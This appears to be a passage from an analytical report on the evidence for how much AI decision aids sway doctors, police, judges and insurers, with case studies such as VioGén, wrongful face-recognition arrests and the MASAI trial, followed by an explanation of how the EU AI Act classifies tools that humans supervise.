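Hospitals can often follow patients long enough to learn who had the disease. The largest trial of this kind, Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard procedure. For the other half, an AI system first scored each scan and used the ranking to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also flagged suspicious areas for the radiologists.

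The ranking cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to an earlier analysis cited in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If the average fell from two readings per scan to 1.12, nearly nine scans in ten had only one reader. Across the whole AI group, more than 45,000 women would have lost a second reading because of the score, not because the radiologist who signed the report chose to skip it.

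The main worry was that cancers would go undetected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

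| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than 20%. It met that standard but did not prove a reduction. ICT&Health's headline about fewer aggressive cancers also overstates the evidence, because Gommers and colleagues present the counts by cancer type, such as 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, only as descriptions.

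The improvement in detection is better established, but it is not a direct measure of lives saved. The percentages in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers must therefore be ones that would have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have caused problems. Early detection helps women with the first kind, but women with the second kind receive treatment they did not need. A longer follow-up could show how many cancers are of each kind.

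The trial also tested the scoring and the detection support together, so the benefit could have come entirely from the detection support, with the loss of second readings doing slight harm. Separating the two effects would require a third group in which two radiologists read every scan with detection support. The saving does not apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads a mammogram and there is no second reading to remove.

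### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a decision-support tool at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary-care chain in Nairobi. Clinicians who had the tool still made the first decision themselves. The tool ran in the background while they filled in the patient's record, and warned them if a language model found a possible error.

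Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. If 25 in every 100 diagnoses contained an error, a 16% reduction would leave 21. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

These clinicians, like the participants in some of the experiments, committed to an answer before they saw any advice. The study did not compare this with giving advice at the start, so it can't show whether the order mattered.

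The study's main weakness is that the reviewers judged written records. A tool that prompts clinicians to record symptoms more fully can make care look better in those records even if the patient receives the same treatment. OpenAI, which supplied the language model, also took part in the study. An independent trial that measured patients' health would be much more convincing.

### What happens when the tool goes away

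These comparisons all assume that a doctor's unaided skill stays constant, but it may change after months of working with a tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility at four Polish centres for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, is the source of the International AI Safety Report's example of doctors losing skill.

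The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and afterwards used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

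Doctors who expect the software to point out growths may search less actively, and keep doing so when it is off. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection. The later examinations with AI support this possibility, since doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, examinations with AI should have detected adenomas at least as often as the earlier ones without it.

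Measuring a tool's benefit after people have become used to it can overstate that benefit. In the later period, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. A hospital that looked only at those months would credit the tool with a gain of about 3 points, even though detection was higher before anyone had it. If doctors did lose skill, part of that gain only offset a loss the tool had caused. The same problem could arise with risk scores in courts, but no comparable study has removed a score from judges who had relied on it for years.

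### Partial influence and useful influence

Judges depart from scores often enough to show that the software does not decide every case. They also return to old habits, and some courts respond much more than others. But a tool that judges often overrule can still have a material influence on particular decisions. At the cut-off in Kentucky, about 5 or 6 of every 100 defendants went home without paying because of the recommendation. It settled the outcome for them, even if the judge would have ignored it in most of the other cases.

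Their files look like those of defendants the judge would have released anyway, so an individual defendant would find it very hard to prove that a recommendation had changed the judge's decision.

Helpful medical tools do more than assist, though their good results can tempt people to treat them as mere assistance. In the Swedish trial, the system could save radiologists' time only by changing who looked at each scan, and it could raise detection only by changing what the radiologists concluded.

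A tool's influence on decisions also depends on conditions its provider does not control, such as whether a legislature uses the score to set a default decision, or how a busy court behaves once a reform is no longer new. Kentucky's judges responded less to the tool in 2016 than in 2011, and a provider who had to predict their behaviour before the tool went into use would have had little evidence to rely on.

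## Audits, inquiries and case reports

Auditors, journalists and courts usually start with a decision that went wrong and work back through the case file. They can find out who saw the tool's output, what other evidence was available and who approved the result. That is enough to prove sign-off failed in a particular case, and often to show how.

Inquiries and case reports can't show how often a tool fails. People open a file after a killing or a wrongful arrest, but nobody investigates a case in which police protected the victim in time. If two police forces each made five wrongful arrests after a face-recognition match, their files might look alike even though one force had run 500 searches and the other 500,000. The evidence in a file also varies in strength. A claim in a lawsuit, for example, is one side's account until the other side admits it or a court tests it.

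### Spain's risk scores for victims of domestic violence

The officer in the opening example, who confirms a "medium" risk level, does roughly what Spanish police do with VioGén, a system the Interior Ministry launched in 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation, describes how it works. An officer interviews the woman, looks at documents and other evidence, and answers 35 questions, such as whether the abuser used a weapon. Some answers, such as those about signs of jealousy or suicidal tendencies in the abuser, count more than others. Until 2025, the result was one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. A woman at the top level could get round-the-clock protection, while one at the bottom got mainly follow-up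 calls.

Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain in the academic poster *Policía predictiva*. Officials told the New York Times that police accepted the score about 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) attributes the same figure to *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by Eticas that relied on limited data.

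A low override rate can mean that officers rubber-stamp the score, or that they check it carefully and the tool is usually right. The 95% acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping, although people often cite it as proof. The rate also counts some disagreement as acceptance, because the one-way rule prevents officers from lowering a level they think is too high.

The rate at which officers changed risk levels limits how many mistakes they could have corrected. In 2024, 83% of active cases were rated negligible or low risk. According to the ministry, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% at low risk reported further harm. In 1,000 cases with those proportions, about 830 women would have negligible or low scores, and 66 to 116 of them would report further harm. Officers who changed 5% of all levels would change 50. Even if they changed only the levels of women who would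 go on to report further harm, they would miss at least 16.

In those figures, about one woman in seven at the "low" level reported more harm, so giving these women mainly follow-up calls depended on a decision about how to spend police time as well as on a prediction. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* criticises that allocation, reporting that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it. Eticas blames the algorithm for giving more weight to physical than to psychological violence, but a shortage of officers could produce a similar result. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

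### Deaths after a low score

By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had previously assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose the women's scores, so The New York Times examined a judicial agency's reports on 98 women killed after an assessment and found that 55 had scored negligible or low. Australia's ABC News later reported 274 deaths.

Most of the 98 women killed had low scores, but this alone does not show that the scores failed, because most women in the system had low scores too. If the scores were unrelated to the risk of homicide, about 81 of the 98 would have been at the lowest levels, in line with the 83% of all active cases. Only 55 were, which implies that women at medium risk or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women below it, despite receiving more protection. This is a rough estimate, because the deaths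 come from reports published between 2010 and 2022 and the 83% is from 2024.

The ministry objected that some of these killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It also pointed out that homicide is rare, affecting about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), Martínez Garay and colleagues at two universities in Valencia also advise against judging VioGén by these deaths. Any system that tried to predict nearly all of them would raise very many false alarms.

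The ministry's main evidence that VioGén works is a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. Martínez Garay and colleagues consider the claim consistent with the available data, but they stress how hard it is to know what would have happened without the system. Spain passed a major law on violence against women in 2004 and set up new protections under it, so the score may explain only part of the fall.

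A low risk score can affect later decisions. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk and protect her adequately.

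The judge was supposed to give a second opinion on the police assessment, but repeated it by citing the score. Other judges use VioGén differently. One told the BBC (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*) that it is one element among many, and that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with negligible or low scores.

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. A few days later a court granted her a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it, according to family and friends. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating. The low score still seems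 to have influenced what the police did, even after the court had decided that she needed more protection.

Much can also go wrong before an officer sees a score. Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview, and her neighbours said the police never questioned them. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low scores because she was afraid to tell local officers everything. Once a specialist lawyer helped her, her risk level rose to extreme. Better answers on the form changed her score without an override, so an override log would not show what happened. It also would not show that an officer who disliked a score had gone back and changed an answer.

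These cases can't show how much VioGén influences police and judges in general. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that no one has done the studies needed to find out.

### The revised system

Spain introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024. New rules for using it followed in mid-2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). The Interior Ministry's security department issued them to police forces as *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

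The new rules abolish the lowest level, whose Spanish name meant that police had detected no risk. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledges that the name was inconsistent with the serious attacks some women assigned to it later suffered. Four levels remain, from low to extreme, each with compulsory protective measures. Officers must reassess an active case within 72 hours at the extreme level, 7 days at high and 30 days at medium. At the low level they have 60 or 90 days, depending on whether a court has ordered protection.

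The rules only let officers raise the level, and only because of evidence that the form doesn't cover. They still describe the final assessment as the officer's own, whether or not the officer agrees with the system. Allowing only increases makes sense if underestimating danger is much worse than overestimating it. But it also means that human review can't correct a false alarm until the next assessment, and the patrols that a false alarm requires may leave fewer for another woman.

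The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad also states that VioGén-2 does not use machine learning or adjust its own thresholds. That matters for whether EU law counts it as AI, but an officer has the same difficulty judging a result from a fixed formula as one from a machine-learning system.

Outsiders still have little data to check VioGén. By 2024, the government had refused to open the algorithm to external audit. Martínez Garay and colleagues found signs that it protected women born outside Spain less well, but they say their data are too incomplete for a firm conclusion. Ground News' *The new VioGén-2 system will improve risk assessment in gender-based violence* (2026), an aggregator's copy of a Spanish report, mentions a contract to review and improve VioGén-2's assessment tools.

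### One face match and its approvals

Police forces in the United States commonly tell officers that a face-recognition match is only a lead, which they must confirm with other evidence. The case of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, shows how a match can get through several approvals despite this safeguard. Most of the details come from her lawsuit, as described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* and Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report.

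In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a face-search service, which returned a different woman, Lipps, as a match. Lipps lived about 1,200 miles away and says she had never been to North Dakota.

The West Fargo police, who held the Clearview licence, declined to seek charges on the match because no other evidence supported it. A Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, used the same match to apply for an arrest warrant. Lipps alleges that he presented it as a positive identification without disclosing that nobody had verified it. She also alleges that he failed to check her travel and bank records and ignored her neck tattoo, which the woman in the surveillance footage did not have.

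Heck got the warrant, and US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. A Tennessee jail held her for 108 days without bail as a fugitive. She says no one interviewed her in that time. North Dakota then took custody of her, and she faced eight felony charges and a $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped all the charges on 24 December, but by then she had lost her home and her car.

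After the detective's application, each official had a narrower question to answer. A marshal checks that a warrant is valid and names the right person, and a jail checks that another state wants the prisoner. Neither would normally compare photographs. If four officials examined the evidence independently and each caught half of all wrong matches, only one wrong match in 16 would get past all of them. If the last three relied on the first one's conclusion, half of the wrong matches would get through, even though the file would still contain four approvals.

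The city and its police department acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026, and the mayor said they had addressed the errors as soon as they found them. Lipps sued that September. In November, CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by a face-recognition vendor, reported that the police deny wrongdoing, so her account of what the detective told the court remains an allegation. If West Fargo did decline to act on the same match, that is the most useful detail in the case, because it suggests that the software alone did not make the arrest inevitable.

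### Other arrests, and how many there are

A casino's face-recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer, Richard Jager, called his sergeant about the contradiction, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager said he suspected a conspiracy involving someone at the state's vehicle-licensing department. He has since admitted the mistake under oath.

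This is a clear case of automation bias. The licence was strong evidence against the match, but Jager explained it away instead of doubting the software. Asking a supervisor did not prevent the arrest, because the sergeant also treated the match as sufficient grounds. In January 2026, Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened and that a match needs corroboration. The department had no policy on the technology, and Jager testified that its custom was to accept matches. Killinger's lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests on this basis, but that number has not been established.

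A written policy doesn't necessarily prevent the mistake. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, although his lawsuit states that department policy treated face recognition matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech reports in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his case. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion, and denied the detective qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials, at this stage. The ruling does not decide whether the detective relied on the match alone.

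In a Florida case, facial recognition software listed Robert Dillon as a possible match for a man who had approached a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports his allegation that an officer treated the result as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. If so, even a careful judge reviewing the application could not have weighed that evidence. The Jacksonville sheriff's office, one of several agencies involved, declined to comment because of the litigation.

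Dillon's lawyers counted at least 15 wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States when he sued in June 2026, and CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, put the number at over a dozen. By late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a policing research group, knew of at least 16. These are minimum figures because defendants may never learn that software identified them. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union adds that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of arrests that followed them.

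### Police reports with no first draft

Some American police forces use software that drafts officers' reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns the camera's audio into a narrative. The officer edits the narrative and signs it as their own account.

To audit an officer's review of an AI-drafted report, an investigator would compare the draft with the signed report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, investigated Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, in 2025 and found that it did not keep the original draft. An Axon manager had said the company chose this deliberately to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work. Axon says officers remain responsible for their reports and must review and approve them.

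Without the software's draft, nobody can calculate even an override rate. Suppose a signed report states that a suspect "reached for his waistband". The officer may remember seeing this, or may have overlooked the software's error. At trial, a defence lawyer can question the officer about it but can't show whether the officer or the software wrote the sentence. Counting edits would not be enough either, because an officer could correct ten spelling mistakes and leave the false sentence in place.

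### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent offence. The result can affect decisions about day release and parole, and staff can change it. According to press reports in 2021, staff disagreed with the algorithm 3.2% of the time.

That rate alone is as ambiguous as the 95% for VioGén, but the evidence on RisCanvi's accuracy makes it more worrying. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that RisCanvi is fairly good at identifying prisoners with a low risk of violent reoffending but much worse at identifying those with a high risk. Research by bodies attached to the Catalan government and an external audit that the government published in 2024 also found many false positives, meaning people rated as dangerous who did not reoffend.

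Suppose RisCanvi rates 150 of 1,000 prisoners as high-risk, and 100 of those 150 would not commit another violent offence. Staff who change 3.2% of ratings would change 32. Even if all 32 changes went to those 100 prisoners, 68 would remain false positives. However, a false positive is not always a mistake that staff could have noticed. A prisoner with a one-in-three chance of further violence may deserve a high rating, even though they will probably not commit any.

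The damage therefore depends on what officials do with a high rating. Martínez Garay and colleagues think the Catalan authorities understand its limits and accept that it should not automatically lead to harsher conditions. But prosecutors tend to give medium and high ratings great weight when courts review these decisions. The researchers also found that prisoners with mental health problems, addictions or very poor backgrounds were treated unusually severely, but foreigners were not. They could analyse this because Catalonia publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi. Spain's Interior Ministry does not do the same for VioGén.

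### Insurance denials that a doctor signs

American health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and doctors they employ approve refusals made on medical grounds. Two disputes concern how much those doctors decide.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement. They claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions, which its medical directors base on official criteria and the terms of the plan.

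The families present the reversals as evidence of a 90% error rate, but patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal. The appeal rate matters more for oversight. If patients appeal 2 of every 1,000 denials, the other 998 are never reviewed, so a company that counted only successful appeals would find almost no errors.

STAT, a health-news outlet, reported in 2023, citing internal documents, that staff were told to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. If that is right, staff could in principle disagree with the algorithm, but they would miss their target if they did so often. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. He did not rule on whether the software had made the decisions.

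The dispute over Cigna is about how quickly its doctors rejected claims. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that a system called PxDx identified claims for tests that were not on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis, and that company doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, so the process could only run at that volume if the doctors did not read the patients' files.

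Cigna denies that this was improper. It says that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it is used for routine and inexpensive procedures, and that patients had already received the care. Matching codes may need little medical judgement, but Cigna would then have to defend the list and could not count the doctor's signature as an individual review. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed, again without deciding whether the allegations were true.

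### Rulings that judges had to withdraw

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors produced by AI. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law named people who were not parties to the case.

Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT without permission, and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Each judge wrote that the draft had gone out before his office completed its usual checks, and both said they had since tightened their procedures. The letters are admissions, so there is little doubt about the basic facts, but they come from the people responsible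 for the mistakes.

In June 2025, Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order that relied on cases that did not exist. The winning side's lawyer had drafted the order, and the appeals court suspected that AI had invented the cases. Fake cases from AI can therefore end up in a court order even if the judge's staff do not use AI. Courts have long let lawyers draft orders for a judge to sign, but this works only if the judge checks them.

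In all three cases, lawyers for the losing side spotted the errors. They had a strong reason to read the ruling closely, and anyone can look up a case to see whether it exists. It would be much harder to prove that a draft had led a judge to overlook a good argument, since every case it cited could be real and every quotation accurate.

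## How the EU AI Act classifies a tool that a human supervises

The EU AI Act classifies a tool as high-risk based on what it is for and which tasks it performs. If a judge detains someone after a "high" risk score, how carefully the judge considered the case has almost no bearing on the tool's classification. Providers have to classify a tool before they put it on the market, when no judge has yet followed or overruled it.

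A provider can work out the class by answering six questions:

1. Is the software an AI system?
2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one (Article 6(1))?
3. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III (Article 6(2))?
4. Does it profile people?
5. Does it meet one of the four conditions of the filter, the exemption for limited tasks (Article 6(3))?
6. Is it part of a larger system that does more?

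These rules do not cover software that is not an AI system. The questions about profiling, the filter and larger systems matter only for tools listed in Annex III, because regulated products cannot use the filter.

### Which software counts as AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition.

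Some influential tools may therefore fall outside the Act. Kentucky's 2011 checklist changed bail decisions, but a court officer adding up fixed points on a form probably doesn't involve the inference that the Act's definition of an AI system requires.

A tool that doesn't use machine learning may still fall under the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus, lists AI technologies for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, including expert systems, which typically apply rules that people wrote. Spain's police therefore cannot assume that VioGén-2 is outside the Act just because it uses a fixed formula.

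### Regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if those laws require a third party to assess the product. The radiologist's software from the opening examples would normally be covered as a medical device.

The European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a legal commentary, gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. This software is a safety component even if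 the provider describes it as an energy-saving feature, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire.

The Act's definition of a safety component refers to the consequences of the component's failure, with no exception for failures that someone catches. A manufacturer would therefore have little support for arguing that a failure of its diagnostic component endangers nobody because a doctor would notice. The experiments with clinicians also suggest that doctors often miss subtle errors. The argument would not help a provider whose software is itself the medical device, since that software can qualify as high-risk without being a safety component.

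A few tools fall under both Article 6(1) and Annex III. Their providers follow the assessment procedure in the product law. These tools stay high-risk even if they meet a condition of the filter, because the filter only removes a classification that comes from Annex III.

### What the tool is for

Annex III covers eight areas, including law enforcement and the administration of justice. A tool used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses that the annex lists, and the list is exhaustive. For example, a program that assigns hearings to courtrooms is used in the field of justice, but it is high-risk only if a listed use covers it.

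The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. Misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition, even if the provider could have foreseen it. Suppose a company sells a program that searches case law, and a judge types in a defendant's history and asks how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The judge's question does not by itself change the program's intended purpose.

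Providers cannot choose a tool's class just by wording its instructions carefully. The European Commission considers a disclaimer in the terms of service insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. If the company's brochure showed a judge asking that question, forbidding it in the terms of service would not help.

The Commission takes a similar approach to general-purpose tools such as chatbots. If the provider presents a tool as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. On this reading, a chatbot that its provider advertises for "any kind of professional writing" could be high-risk even if no court has bought it.

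If a provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, a deployer that ignores the exclusion can take on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of building an AI agent to sift job applications.

The relevant high-risk entries also cover tools that private companies use on a public authority's behalf, so an authority cannot avoid them by hiring a contractor. A company acts on an authority's behalf only if the authority has delegated the work to it or asked for its help with specific cases. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its own legal duty to detect money laundering is acting for itself, so the Commission does not class its tool under law enforcement.

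### What human involvement can change

In paragraph 70 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the tool's intended purpose includes a listed use. Having a person review the output does not change that purpose.

Under paragraph 71, a provider does not change a tool's intended purpose just by writing in the instructions that a judge must review every score. The definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use, but paragraph 71 gives them a more limited role. They help to establish which tasks the tool performs, and the provider can use that information to show that the filter applies. The type and degree of human involvement can help to show that a task is narrow and procedural, that it is preparatory, or that it only improves work a person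 has already finished.

Suppose a program extracts dates from case files, and a clerk then reads the files and writes the chronology. The clerk's role supports the provider's claim that the program only does preparatory work. But if the provider of a reoffending score adds the sentence "a judge must approve every decision", the software's task is no narrower, because it still makes the same prediction before the judge reviews it.

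Lawyers describe this part of the draft differently. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, follows paragraph 70 and states that human involvement does not remove high-risk status. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) correctly warns employers that a human's formal decision may not keep a tool out of the high-risk class, but calls the tool's actual influence on decisions the key consideration. This overstates the role of influence, because a tool is on the list for its purpose, and influence matters only when the provider tries to use the filter.

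Under the draft, a tool's risk class also does not depend on whether the person supervising it can overturn its output. A judge can overturn any risk score, so an exemption on that basis would cover nearly every tool that leaves the final decision to a court.

The filter exempts deployers as well as providers from the high-risk duties, so an exemption based on human review would also remove the duty to keep reviewing. A police force could buy a tool that was exempt because two officers checked every result, then have only one officer check them the following year.

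### Profiling

A tool on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. AI systems always process data automatically, so a provider only has to check whether the tool uses personal data to evaluate people.

Most risk scores in courts and policing profile people, which means they use personal data to evaluate them. A tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, uses the defendant's record to evaluate their likely behaviour. It cannot qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption from high-risk status, even if judges study every score and rarely follow one.

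Some tools handle information about people without profiling them. According to the European Commission, simply classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them. The Commission also gives the example of a customs system that evaluates goods rather than people, using routes, payment methods and descriptions of the goods to find consignments that may break the rules.

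The person profiled may also be the one making the decision, rather than the one it affects. In another of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. Checking for such departures could qualify for the filter, but this system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, which is profiling, so it stays high-risk. To qualify for the filter, software that detects inconsistent sentencing in a court would need to compare the sentences without profiling the judges.

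### The four conditions of the filter

The Act's exemption from high-risk status is for tools that do not materially influence decisions. Recital 53, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, defines these as tools that do not affect the substance of a decision, and thereby its outcome, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

This sounds like the causal test of influence, which asks whether the decision would change if only the output changed. But providers do not have to run that experiment. They have to show that the tool meets at least one of four conditions, each of which describes a type of task. The European Commission illustrates them with examples like these:

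| Condition | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Linking the conclusions of a decision to the evidence | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
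| Preparatory task | Supplying the relevant law and internal guidelines | Recommending an outcome in the individual case |

A tool needs to meet only one of the conditions to qualify for the exception. The provider then does not have to assess separately whether the tool could cause significant harm. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain, but it interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets them in light of the requirement that the tool should not materially influence the outcome.

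If a supposedly procedural tool affects the substance of decisions, its provider will have trouble defending the exemption. But a provider cannot get the exemption just by showing that a tool has little effect, because that is not one of the four conditions. This applies even if the evidence comes from a randomised trial, like the one in Dane County, which found that a recommendation hardly changed judges' decisions.

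Scores and rankings fail the first condition because they involve a value judgement about information that matters to the decision. In the Commission's example of visa applications, software that scans and files documents can qualify, but not if it also hides documents, suggests next steps or assesses the applicant's credibility. Software that returns incomplete forms to applicants could qualify, even though this may delay their applications.

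The classification of a preparatory task depends mainly on its role in the decision and how close it is to the final human decision. Indexing, searching and linking files organise material for the official before the assessment starts. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluates the individual case has already begun that assessment. In paragraph 108, the Commission describes such a tool as playing a "decisive role", even though a person may reject the recommendation. This is a rule about types of output and not a finding about behaviour, since people sometimes reject most of the advice they receive, as the dermatologists did when it contradicted a wrong first answer.

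The condition about improving finished work is hard to apply. Software that flags errors in a finished decision can qualify, but the Commission adds that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. Suppose software detects that an official used the wrong income figure to refuse a benefit. If the official corrects the figure and grants the benefit, the claimant's position has changed. The two statements may be compatible because the software only flagged the error and the official made the change, but the draft does not explicitly state this. The limit matters because a tool can strongly influence people even after they have made an initial decision, as GPT-4 did with the physicians in the chest-pain experiment.

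The condition about decision patterns allows software a more substantial role. The software can compare a completed decision with earlier ones and report a discrepancy, and an official can then review the decision and replace it. But the official must have finished the original assessment first, the software must not propose a new one, and there must be a "proper human review". The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review of both the original evidence and the discrepancy.

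Human review is part of the legal condition here, because a comparison tool whose output replaced decisions without that review would not qualify. Paragraph 71 omits this condition from its list of what human involvement can help to prove. The omission is probably an oversight, and the Commission could easily correct it in the final version. Even then, a provider's promise of review would not be enough, because the tool would still have to be limited to comparing decisions that people had already made.

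### Tools made of several parts

In paragraphs 75 and 90, the European Commission says that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a tool into modules that each do something minor. AI systems count as one system if they work together for a listed purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A module that could have used the filter by itself loses the exemption when it is part of such a system. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

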